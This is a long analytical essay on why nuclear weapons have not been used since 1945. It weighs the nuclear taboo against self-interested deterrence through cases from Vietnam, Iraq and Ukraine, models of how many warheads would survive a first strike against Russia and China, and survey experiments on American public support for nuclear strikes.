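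A 1967 study for the Defense Department by the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues supports a more practical explanation. It found that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that large American bases would be excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied similar weapons to the other side. Bundy may not have feared such retaliation, but the risk of it was a real military reason for restraint.

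When North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon closed the group down, fearing a leak. News of the study leaked anyway, and the public outcry infuriated President Johnson.

In 1969 Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draw up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large anti-war protests that October. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons or bombing North Vietnam's dikes would have caused an uproar at home and abroad and hurt relations with Moscow and Beijing. Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in an actual crisis.

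Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not share the nuclear taboo but was constrained by other people's belief in it. The protesters opposed the war as a whole and knew nothing of Duck Hook, so their protests do not show how strongly people opposed nuclear weapons in particular. Still, if Nixon expected a special outcry over nuclear use, his restraint was both self-interested and dependent on a norm. A leader who cares only about votes and alliances may hold back because voters and allies think the act is wrong.

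### Iraq, 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies faced Iraq's army, which was the world's fourth largest and had chemical weapons. American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." President George H. W. Bush decided in December not to answer even a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, though his government kept its public threats vague.

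Tannenwald argues that small nuclear weapons would have suited a desert war, with troops massed far from civilians, but Colin Powell's memoir suggests otherwise. Cheney asked to see the options, and a staff study found that seriously damaging one dispersed Iraqi division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell had the study destroyed and wrote that it left him in no doubt that such weapons were impractical on a battlefield.

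The simplest explanation for this restraint is that the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this but argues that the United States had good alternatives partly because it had spent decades avoiding dependence on weapons it considered unacceptable. Her argument has some support, since Kennedy's advisers built up conventional forces partly because massive retaliation appalled them. But the growing Soviet arsenal was also making American threats of nuclear war less believable, so deterrence was also a reason for the buildup.

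The conduct of the war suggests that officials objected to nuclear weapons specifically, not just to killing civilians. American bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from disease and shortages. Tannenwald thinks the taboo may even have made such attacks easier to accept by drawing attention away from the harm conventional weapons can do.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

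Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that have them. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states and judged that the non-nuclear side had started five. These five include China's intervention in Korea and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. Paul argues that the attackers relied partly on the taboo, because they could not deter a nuclear response themselves.

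Egypt's leaders knew that Israel had nuclear weapons (20 to 25 in 1973, by one account). They expected Israel to use them only if its heartland was in danger, so they limited their attack to the occupied Sinai. General Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, wrote that his army was too weak to attempt more in any case. The Argentine junta considered but dismissed the possibility that Britain might use nuclear weapons if it was losing the Falklands. Two Argentine officials told Paul in 1990 that they had expected world anger and pressure from the superpowers to prevent it.

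The Argentine testimony supports Paul's argument better than the Egyptian calculation does, although Paul heard it eight years after the war. Egypt's leaders mainly thought that the Sinai was not important enough for Israel to start a nuclear war over. Deterrence theory can also explain this, since it predicts that nobody will believe a threat out of proportion to the stakes. Israel's weapons may even have helped keep the attack small, which would be a partial success for deterrence. Egypt was running a real risk, since Israel reportedly put its nuclear forces on alert during the war.

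### Explanations from self-interest

Defenders of a self-interested account have five main replies to these cases, and each works much better for some wars than for others.

| Reason for restraint | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's allies might retaliate | Vietnam, which had Soviet and Chinese support | The American monopoly, when nobody else had a bomb |
| Too few bombs | The monopoly and the first year in Korea | Vietnam, when the United States had tens of thousands |
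| Poor targets | Korea, where enemy troops were hard to locate in time | Bases in Manchuria, which American generals thought nuclear weapons could hit effectively |
| Conventional weapons were enough | Iraq in 1991 | Vietnam, where they did not bring victory |
| Nuclear use would set a dangerous precedent | Iraq in 1991, when officials worried about the long-term consequences | Korea, where Tannenwald found little sign of this concern |

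Each war in the table has at least one practical explanation for non-use, but no single explanation covers them all. Governments often have different reasons at different times, so this doesn't refute the self-interested account. But it makes the account hard to test, because a defender can usually find a suitable reason after the fact. The taboo explanation has a similar weakness when Tannenwald attributes poor preparations or good conventional alternatives to earlier distaste for nuclear weapons.

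Scott Sagan puts most weight on the precedent that using a nuclear weapon would set. If a country gains from using one, others may do the same or build their own weapons for protection. Even a small increase in the risk of a later attack could outweigh the military gain. Suppose a nuclear attack on the country's own cities would do 100 times as much harm as the first use did good. Raising the chance of that attack by one percentage point would then cancel the gain.

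This is still self-interest, but it is no longer mutual vulnerability, because the danger comes from other countries at a later date, when the leader who ordered the strike may have left office. The argument also relies partly on a shared convention. If governments held back only because they feared retaliation, an attack on a defenceless country would not make them less afraid of each other. It would change how they behaved towards one another only if they were also holding back because everyone else was. Tannenwald replies to Sagan that leaders spoke of moral obligation as well as prudence, which is true of McNamara and Rusk but not of Nixon or Dulles.

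### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Three nuclear-armed countries, the United States, Britain and France, have sent it arms, but none of them has promised to fight for it.

In the autumn of 2022 Ukrainian forces were advancing on the city of Kherson, where about 30,000 Russian troops risked being cut off. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports, from Bob Woodward's book *War*, that in late September American intelligence put the chance of President Putin using a small nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded those troops. Earlier estimates had been 5 and then 10 per cent. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, citing the New York Times, links the increase to an intercepted conversation in which General Sergei Surovikin discussed using nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian forces from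 crossing the Dnieper towards Crimea. However, it dates that conversation to October, after the 50 per cent estimate in Woodward's account. An unnamed American official confirmed that intelligence reports had pointed to a growing risk, but did not confirm the 50 per cent figure.

American officials disagreed about how serious the danger of Russian nuclear use was. *US officials divided over new intelligence suggesting Russian military discussed scenarios* (Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen) describes an assessment that Russian officers had talked about when to use a nuclear weapon. The assessment was not made with high confidence, and some readers thought it took the conversations out of context. According to Babel, American officials considered nuclear use unlikely and saw no sign that Russia was moving its weapons. But the US government prepared "rigorously" for a strike, according to *US prepared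 ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* (Sciutto). William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", according to NBC Boston.

Several things might have restrained Putin. In Woodward's account, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart in October and said that if Russie used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider its limits on weapons for Ukraine, and China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. President Biden warned Putin of "catastrophic consequences". None of these reported warnings included an explicit threat of nuclear retaliation. If they deterred Putin, it was through the prospect of conventional losses, isolation and perhaps a war with NATO, a much weaker threat than the certain destruction of Russian cities.

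American officials also gave credit to China's leader, Xi Jinping, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to Kyiv Post. Both had signalled their opposition to nuclear use. Putin may have listened because he needed their trade, but a norm held by others would again be part of the explanation.

Sceptics doubt that Putin ever came close to using nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War (2022) pointed out that the war had crossed his stated red lines several times without a nuclear response, although the institute could not say what would provoke one. *Another Crazy Train* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) criticised reports that grossly exaggerated the danger, including one about a nuclear convoy supposedly heading for Ukraine. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November (*Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, Arms Control Today). Ukraine never surrounded the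 30,000 Russian troops there, so nobody knows what Putin would have done if it had.

The war has since moved further into Russia. Ukrainian troops occupied part of the Kursk region in 2024, and Ukrainian drones and missiles regularly hit targets far from the front. Russia responded by widening its official conditions for nuclear use. According to the Ukrainian news site Vlasti.net (2026), former president Dmitry Medvedev claimed in November 2026 that events had already met those conditions, but that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" to act. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) interprets such threats as an attempt to bully the West, made by a leader who does not want a nuclear war. Andreas Umland argues in Nowa Europa Wschodnia that nuclear use could do Moscow more harm than good. Both views are consistent with self-interest, but neither requires Ukraine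 to be able to retaliate.

Mutual vulnerability is easier to see in how Washington and Moscow treated each other. They did not fight directly. For months in 2024, Biden refused to let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia because he feared escalation, though he allowed it that November.

The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 add only a little evidence. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither attacker used any. In June 2025 the United States dropped fourteen of its largest conventional bombs on buried nuclear sites, a kind of target that planners have often cited as a reason to keep nuclear weapons. But neither attacker was close to losing, so the strikes mostly support the view that conventional weapons were enough. Iran's missile attacks on Israel are another case, like those Paul lists, of a nuclear-armed state failing to deter a non-nuclear opponent.

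### What this means for nuclear rivals

These wars limit how much of nuclear non-use mutual vulnerability can explain, but it could still be enough to stop two nuclear rivals from attacking each other. The wars also weaken some of the evidence that it is enough. Deterrence would have strong support if nuclear states had regularly used their weapons on opponents that could not retaliate and never on each other. But they have been used in war only against Japan in 1945, and whatever restrained the United States in Vietnam probably also had some effect on its policy towards the Soviet Union.

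The size of this effect is uncertain because none of these wars threatened the survival of the United States. Rusk, who found nuclear weapons abhorrent, later wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, "with the possible exception" of a massive Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe. He thought such an attack unlikely, but American nuclear planners worried about it more than any other war, and his moral objection might not have held if it had happened.

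## What states built, and how many weapons would survive a first strike

The United States and the Soviet Union went on competing for a quarter of a century after the mid-1960s. If neither could escape mutual vulnerability, neither had much reason to keep trying, and both should have cared less about the allies and territory that once gave states a military advantage. Either their governments misunderstood their position, or that position was less fixed than the theory assumes.

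### The race that went on

In the 1960s, American officials stopped describing damage limitation as a goal of their nuclear forces, but they kept buying weapons suited to it. Damage limitation means destroying enough of an enemy's weapons, on the ground or in flight, to meaningfully reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country. The MX missile, which entered service in 1986, carried ten warheads accurate enough to threaten hardened silos. The Trident II missile gave American submarines a similar ability from 1990. The Soviet Union also built weapons suited to damage limitation. Its 308 SS-18 missiles could carry about 3,000 warheads, roughly three for every American silo.

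Submarines and mobile missiles were supposed to make this effort pointless, because an attacker would not be able to find them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that American intelligence was much better at tracking both than most analysts believed. Early Soviet submarines were so noisy that American listening arrays could detect them across an ocean, according to *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024). The arrays' range fell sharply as Soviet submarines became quieter, so the United States added sensors in narrow passages. On land, it spent heavily on intercepting signals from Soviet mobile missiles, and sometimes located the missiles.

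Tracking many submarines is much easier than destroying them all at once. If the US Navy had known the position of each of fifteen submarines 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would have known all fifteen positions at once only about a fifth of the time. The evidence of tracking shows that Soviet submarines were less safe than people thought, but not that an American first strike would have worked.

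Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) uses declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American leaders kept seeking nuclear advantages in the 1970s, even while negotiating arms control. Green thinks Washington used the arms talks to compete, by trying to limit the number of missiles, where the Soviet Union was strong, while protecting its own lead in quality. He also thinks competition could benefit the United States without a war, by forcing the Soviet Union to spend money protecting its weapons or by reassuring American allies. Supporters of nuclear revolution theory, however, can cite the 1972 treaty that strictly limited missile defences as a sign that both superpowers had accepted their vulnerability.

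In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press argue that secure arsenals are hard to build and hard to keep secure. They call the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s "a double-edged sword", because it discouraged an American attack in peacetime but would have invited one once war broke out.

Two other books question the theory's account of how nuclear weapons affect foreign policy. Francis Gavin argues that the United States worked hard to stop other countries from getting the bomb because their deterrents would limit its freedom to act. Mark Bell finds that states use the protection of nuclear weapons to pursue goals they already had, which can make them more assertive.

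### Mistake, insurance or opportunity

Jervis thought the arms race was a mistake. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that planners were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, as if destroying most of the enemy's forces would protect their own country.

Avey notes that many supporters of the theory presented it as advice to governments, not as a prediction of their behavior. This makes the arms race less of a problem for the theory, but it also makes non-use weaker evidence for it. If leaders misunderstood mutual vulnerability badly enough to waste fortunes trying to escape it, we should be less confident that understanding it kept them from attacking.

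A defender can answer that deciding whether to start a nuclear war requires much less understanding than deciding which weapons to build. A president may believe an admiral who says a new missile will improve the nuclear balance, and waste a few billion dollars if the admiral is wrong, but still see that starting a nuclear war would be a disaster.

Damage limitation can also serve as insurance, because a government that is thoroughly deterred from starting a nuclear war can still want weapons that would reduce its losses if one began anyway. Glaser and Fetter (2016) distinguish this purpose from deterrence with an example from the Johnson administration. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told the president that if the United States could reduce its deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this was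 probably wrong, because it is hard to imagine what a president would do at the risk of 10 million American lives but not at the risk of 120 million, even though the war with fewer deaths would clearly be less terrible.

Extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, gave the United States another reason to compete. The promise would be easier to believe if a nuclear war would do less damage to American cities. Weapons that could limit that damage would be much less useful to a country that only wanted to deter attacks on itself.

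The sceptics' evidence therefore weakens the theory's claims about arms races more than its claim about nuclear war, which these critics accept. Avey thinks the critics do little to explain why such a war is unlikely, since their arguments suggest that secure arsenals may not stay secure and that competition creates crises. He suggests that leaders become more afraid of losing control as war approaches and forces go on alert. Green doubts that this fear is a sound basis for peace, because the confusion that makes war frightening could also cause it.

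### When retaliation became secure

There is no agreed date on which any of the major powers acquired a secure second strike. The table gives the usual dates and the main reason to doubt each one.

| Country | Usual date | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Early 1960s, with missile submarines and missiles in silos | Bombers may have provided enough retaliation earlier, although Wohlstetter thought their bases were vulnerable |
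| Soviet Union | Mid-1960s | American tracking of Soviet submarines and mobile missiles |
| Britain and France | 1969 and 1972, when their missile submarines were on regular patrol | Few submarines at sea, and missile defences around Moscow |
| China | Anywhere from the mid-1970s to the 2020s | Few missiles that could reach the United States, and uncertainty about their survival |

Much of the disagreement is about how much retaliation counts as enough. Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. They chose the threshold because additional warheads would add relatively little destruction, not because they had estimated how much loss Soviet leaders could tolerate.

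The analysts also left out most of the effects of fire. Glaser and Fetter cite later estimates that 70 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population. Including fire means that a smaller arsenal was enough and that mutual vulnerability began earlier.

*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) explains that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences after being attacked. Neither country ever tried to match the Soviet arsenal. This fits the theory of mutual vulnerability well, because both thought they could stop building long before they reached parity.

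China set a lower standard. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, describes its approach as "first strike uncertainty", or denying an attacker confidence that it can destroy every weapon. Wu concludes from the Soviet threats of 1969 that a little uncertainty is not enough. He writes that foreign governments came to believe in the mid-1970s that China could retaliate, when it deployed a new, longer-range missile. China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s, when their missile units became able to launch independently.

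### How the models count survivors

Researchers who want to know whether a country could retaliate usually build a model of a nuclear attack. They begin with the number of weapons that could reach the attacker, *N*. They then estimate the share that would survive, *s*, the share of survivors that would launch properly, *l*, and the share that would get past any missile defence, *d*. The expected number of warheads that arrive is

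*N* × *s* × *l* × *d*.

The value of *s* depends on what the attacker knows, how accurate its weapons are, and whether the victim has moved its forces out of their bases.

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. Russia then had about 3,500 long-range warheads but far fewer working missiles, bombers and submarines than the Soviet Union had. They assumed that Russian forces were at normal peacetime readiness, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in garrison, and that Russia did not launch before the American warheads arrived. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach the United States, even if American warheads were 20 per cent less accurate or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

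That is a fairly demanding test of the technical inputs, but it keeps the most important assumption, that Russian forces would be at peacetime readiness. In a serious crisis Russia would probably send out submarines and mobile missiles, and its leaders might launch on warning. Lieber and Press warned that an attack might not work and was not likely to happen. Their result is good evidence that Russia's peacetime forces were weak in 2006, but much weaker evidence about a crisis, when an American president would be most likely to consider a first strike.

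Their later work focuses on improvements in accuracy and detection. In a 2009 essay, they estimated that one American land-based warhead had less than a 60 per cent chance of destroying a typical silo in 1985. Adding more warheads could not raise the chance above 90 per cent, because each explosion might interfere with the next. For 2009, they put the chance at about 99 per cent with several Trident II warheads. In an attack on 200 silos, that improvement would cut the average number of survivors from at least 20 to about two. Lieber and Press (2017) add that arms control can make this problem worse. Cutting arsenals while weapons improve leaves an attacker with fewer targets and better means of hitting them, even if each change looks harmless on its own.

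Glaser and Fetter applied similar reasoning to China, but they assumed that an attack would come during a severe crisis or a conventional war, because they considered a surprise attack in peacetime too implausible to be useful. At the time, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 in silos and 25 on vehicles. Glaser and Fetter estimated that if American intelligence had found every silo, there was a 55 to 95 per cent chance that no silo-based missile would survive.

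The mobile missiles were much more likely to survive. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,000 missions against Iraq's roughly 30 mobile launchers without a confirmed kill, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. China is much larger than Iraq and has better air defences, but its launchers are bigger and easier to recognise, and American intelligence has had years to study them. Glaser and Fetter thought China could protect its mobile missiles if it dispersed them early and operated them well, so they assumed that all 25 would survive.

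They then assumed that 80 per cent would launch successfully, which leaves 20 warheads on their way to the United States. With two interceptors assigned to each warhead and a 30 per cent chance of success for each interceptor, 49 per cent of the warheads would get through. The expected number that arrive is

25 × 0.8 × 0.7² ≈ 10.

If China also used decoys and attacked the radars, most of the 20 would get through.

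The same assumptions show how much missile defence depends on the success of the first strike. Suppose that the United States has 44 interceptors and divides them as evenly as it can:

| Chinese missiles that survive | Warheads launched | Interceptors per warhead | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | About one for every two | 67 |
| 25 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 0.1 |

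Cutting the number of surviving warheads from 25 to 5 reduces the average number that get through the defence by about 99 per cent. This is why China worries even about a defence that could never stop its whole arsenal. Li and Wu also argue that the threat from a defence depends on how many interceptors it has relative to the few warheads left after an attack. The table's assumptions favour the defence, because they leave out decoys and treat interceptor failures as independent of one another.

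The order to retaliate also has to reach the missiles. China could let lower-ranking commanders launch if its leaders were dead, but one of those commanders might then launch without permission. China could instead launch as soon as it detected an attack, but a false alarm might start a war. Glaser and Fetter assume that China can solve this problem. If it cannot, their estimate of 10 arriving warheads is too high.

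Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is less confident about China's forces. Wu modelled first strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in each case. Wu concludes that China requires very little certainty for deterrence. That supports Waltz's view that doubt is enough to deter, at least as a description of how China's leaders have thought. No American president came close to ordering such an attack, so we don't know whether the same doubt would have stopped one.

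In RAND estimates cited by Glaser and Fetter, more than twice as many Chinese warheads would survive a US first strike if China's forces were on high alert than if they were on low alert. For an attack in 2017, the estimates were 15 to 27 surviving warheads on low alert and 41 to 72 on high alert. For 2003, they were 6 and 15. China therefore has a reason to disperse its forces early in a crisis, and an American planner who wants to destroy them has a reason to strike before they disperse.

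### China's build-up

China's arsenal has outgrown the models of 2010 and 2016. It had about 500 warheads in early 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) put the number at about 600, and the estimate for January 2026 is about 620. The Pentagon also thinks growth has slowed. Its December 2025 report said that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Schneider warns that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging China's nuclear growth, and quotes an American general who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

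Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that forecasters still expect China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 warheads a year. That is far more than the increase of about 20 implied by the last two estimates, but less than the increase of about 100 the year before.

Few of these warheads are ready to fire. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 may be on missiles, with considerable uncertainty, and that China normally keeps most of the rest in storage. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face a small ready force, but the number of ready warheads could be many times higher after a few weeks of crisis.

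China has also built more than 300 new missile silos, but silos do not hide missiles well. Glaser and Fetter estimate that an attacker would have a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20 of China's older silo-based missiles, which implies a 97 to 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. At those rates, an attack on 300 full silos would leave between one and nine missiles on average. But the attack would need at least 600 warheads at two per silo, and China might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

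This makes the end of New START relevant to China. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, by its own counting rules. An American attack on China's silos would have used a large share of those warheads, leaving fewer to deter Russia. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States has been free to deploy more of its stockpile, which *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates at about 3,700 warheads.

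Li and Wu argue that changing the size of either country's arsenal by half would make little difference to the survival of Chinese weapons, which depends more on whether the United States can find them. This is convincing for mobile missiles and submarines but less so for silos, because their locations are known and the attacker mainly needs enough accurate warheads.

China's missile submarines are improving from a weak position. A 2009 American naval report judged the current class noisier than a Soviet class from the Cold War. The submarines' older missiles also could not reach the American mainland from waters near China, so to strike it the submarines would have had to pass through straits that the United States and its allies can watch. A newer, longer-range missile reduces this problem, and China is developing a quieter submarine. Stefanick (2025) expects new technology to be more useful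 for protecting missile submarines than for threatening them over long periods.

A flight test like China's in July 2026 can give other governments more confidence that a Chinese missile would work, which raises their estimate of *l*. It gives them much less information about *s*, the share of missiles that would survive to be launched.

China may have several reasons for its build-up. Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, thought China was modernising its forces mostly to make them more survivable. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, had warned that new American weapons could push China to expand its arsenal. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao, in an essay summarised by Semafor, emphasises a more political motive. He says Chinese leaders believed that looking weak invited American pressure, and wanted to undermine the United States' confidence in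 its own dominance.

Whether China's buildup fits nuclear revolution theory depends on which of these motives is behind it. A state that doubts its second strike should build until its retaliation is secure, so China's growth so far is compatible with Jervis's version. It is harder to reconcile with Waltz's, because he thought a much smaller force was enough. If China kept building long after its retaliation was assured, or sought the ability to disarm the United States, its behavior would count against both versions. China is nowhere near being able to disarm the United States, since it has about 620 warheads and the American stockpile is 3,700, much of it on submarines.

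### Washington's position and Golden Dome

The United States has never officially accepted mutual vulnerability with China. Talmadge describes how it has long resisted acknowledging this vulnerability. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy left the question open, which frustrated Chinese experts. One asked how the relationship could be healthy if Washington could not answer "so simple a question". The Biden administration's 2022 review did not answer it explicitly either.

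American officials have reasons to avoid saying whether they accept vulnerability to China. If they did accept it, Japan and other allies might conclude that the United States would not risk its own cities for them, and China might feel safer starting a conventional war. Glaser and Fetter still recommend giving up damage limitation against China, because they think that having the capability would add little to deterrence and would encourage both sides to act quickly in a crisis. They argue that American and allied conventional forces should be able to deter a large Chinese attack. That judgement is ten years old, and China's conventional forces have improved a great deal since.

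For years the United States partly accepted mutual vulnerability. It designed its homeland missile defences against small arsenals such as North Korea's and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump changed this policy by ordering a shield against missile attacks from any adversary, including the major powers. The project, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in space. The same order commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability. The United States therefore wants to keep its ability to retaliate while reducing other states' ability to do so.

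In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working before his term ends in January 2029. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system meant to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. The cost is high because satellites orbit the Earth, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. If an enemy launches more missiles at once from the same area, the defender needs more satellites in range, and therefore many more in orbit.

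A shield that could stop a full Chinese attack is a distant prospect, but one that could stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike would be much easier to build and would have the effect shown in the table. Chinese planners have to decide on their forces years in advance, without knowing how well Golden Dome will work. The safe choice is to build more missiles, which Americans may then see as a reason for more defences. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, find a similar spiral that also involves conventional weapons, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

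### Fact, degree or belief

Jervis called mutual vulnerability a fact, but critics of this view argue that it varies, and the models support them on that general point. The number of warheads that would reach an attacker can be 70, 10 or less than one, depending on technology, the size of the arsenal and the victim's readiness. No particular number separates an insecure force from a secure one.

But deterrence does not require knowing exactly how many warheads would survive. Glaser and Fetter treat ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities as the low end of the damage that the United States might hope to avoid. Ten such weapons on the largest American cities would stop economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. If Bundy was right that losing a single city would be a catastrophic blunder, deterrence begins well below ten warheads. The United States and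 Russia are so far above either threshold, at least once their forces are on alert, that Jervis's word is accurate enough for them. Whether 200 or 400 warheads would survive makes no practical difference to a leader deciding whether to attack.

Beliefs about how many weapons would survive a first strike matter because leaders act on those estimates. China's deterrent apparently worked on foreign governments before its own leaders trusted it, and Soviet leaders may have worried about their forces for years after most Western scholars thought they were secure. A false belief can restrain an attacker or frighten a defender, but it can't protect cities if missiles are launched, so American officials can't reduce their country's vulnerability by refusing to acknowledge it.

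Mutual vulnerability between the United States and China is likely and increasing in late 2026, and its weakest point is peacetime readiness. If the United States struck first after Chinese forces had dispersed in a crisis, an American president would have to expect to lose several cities, and perhaps many more. The president could not be certain of those losses, because nobody outside a few secret programmes knows how well the United States can track China's mobile missiles. But an attacker would need to be nearly certain of avoiding them, and no published model of a crisis supports that confidence.

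## Survey experiments and war games

Estimates of how many warheads would survive an attack matter only if the prospect of retaliation makes leaders hold back. The historical record rarely shows how much fear of retaliation contributed to restraint, but experimenters can separate it from other reasons. They randomly assign people to read about an opponent that can retaliate or one that can't, keep the rest of the story the same, and compare the answers. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike.

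An ideal test would have four groups. Two would face an opponent with nuclear weapons and two would not, and one group in each pair would also read a vivid account of what the attack would do to its victims. If fear of retaliation is sufficient, support for nuclear use should be close to zero in both groups that face retaliation, whether or not they read the account. If moral aversion is sufficient, the account should end support even when the opponent cannot retaliate. The best-known experiments each cover only part of this design.

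### When the opponent can hit back

Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran two experiments on representative samples of Americans in 2018. One varied how much people read about the human and material harm that conventional and nuclear attacks cause, and the other varied what they read about the likelihood of nuclear retaliation. Both kinds of information made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*.

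This is direct evidence that each restraint has its own effect, at least on ordinary citizens. It doesn't show which is stronger, because the two treatments were in separate experiments and the Digest reports the direction of the effects but not their size. Neither restraint was complete. Without the vivid information, substantial numbers of Americans, sometimes a majority, were willing to attack. Koch and Wells conclude that the United States has a tradition of non-use and not really a taboo, which is also Paul's view.

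The account of the victims raised self-interested concerns as well as moral ones. People who read it felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less inclined to hold them responsible for their government's actions, but they also thought about the harm that might come to themselves and their own country. It is hard to describe a burning city without reminding readers that their own could be attacked, so even a careful experimenter who is trying to raise only sympathy may also raise fear.

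Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) quantified the danger in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* They had noticed a puzzle in a CNN poll from August 2017. Half of Americans favoured military action in response to North Korea's development of missiles that could reach the American mainland, yet 77 per cent thought North Korea could already hit the United States. The poll did not show whether those who favoured an attack expected no retaliation, or expected it and did not mind.

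The researchers therefore gave 3,000 Americans a fictional news article in which North Korea resumed long-range missile tests. According to UPI (2019), the article gave the probability that each American response would provoke retaliation. Some groups read about conventional strikes and others about nuclear ones, and the number of deaths also varied. In every version, a majority preferred not to strike. But 33 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, and 50 per cent said they would approve of one, according to the report as quoted by Johnstone (2019) in *Survey*.

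The gap between those two figures means that about a sixth of the public would not have chosen the strike but would have accepted it. This matters for any theory in which public opinion restrains a president. Koch and Wells also found more support for a nuclear attack when the president made the decision than when respondents had to make it themselves.

The researchers were most worried by a group of hawks, more than a third of the sample, who approved of a strike in every scenario. The Japan Times (2019) reports that support changed little when the strike was nuclear instead of conventional, and that these hawks would have accepted the deaths of about a million civilians. Neither a taboo on nuclear weapons nor a norm against killing civilians seems to have influenced them much.

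It is less clear that they ignored retaliation. One respondent who favoured a strike saw the choice as a "10 percent chance of retaliation" with a strike and a 100 per cent chance without one. That answer is consistent with great fear, as the earlier condition for a first strike in a crisis shows. In calm conditions, a person who accepts a 10 per cent chance of retaliation must think that retaliation would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good. But for a person who is certain that the enemy will attack anyway, a strike is the better choice at any chance of retaliation below 100 per cent, however terrible the loss. Respondents who favour a strike may therefore fear North Korea very little or a great deal.

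The fictional article may have pushed people towards the second attitude. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) points out that the fictional article omitted diplomatic options and America's ability to deter an attack, and did not explain why Kim Jong Un would start a war that would probably destroy his regime. The fictional article did include a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that military action would probably become less effective as the North's arsenal grew. An article in Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, objected that the survey asked people to consider a preventive attack without mentioning that it would violate the UN Charter. These omissions probably raised support for a strike. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko obtained much lower figures, finding little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea among Americans, Japanese or South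 Koreans, even in response to a North Korean nuclear attack.

Any survey about North Korea is also limited, because North Korea might destroy several American cities but could not destroy American society. Such surveys therefore test Waltz's claim that the mere possibility of retaliation deters, and the results are fairly strong evidence against it, at least as a claim about voters. They are much weaker evidence about a rival such as Russia.

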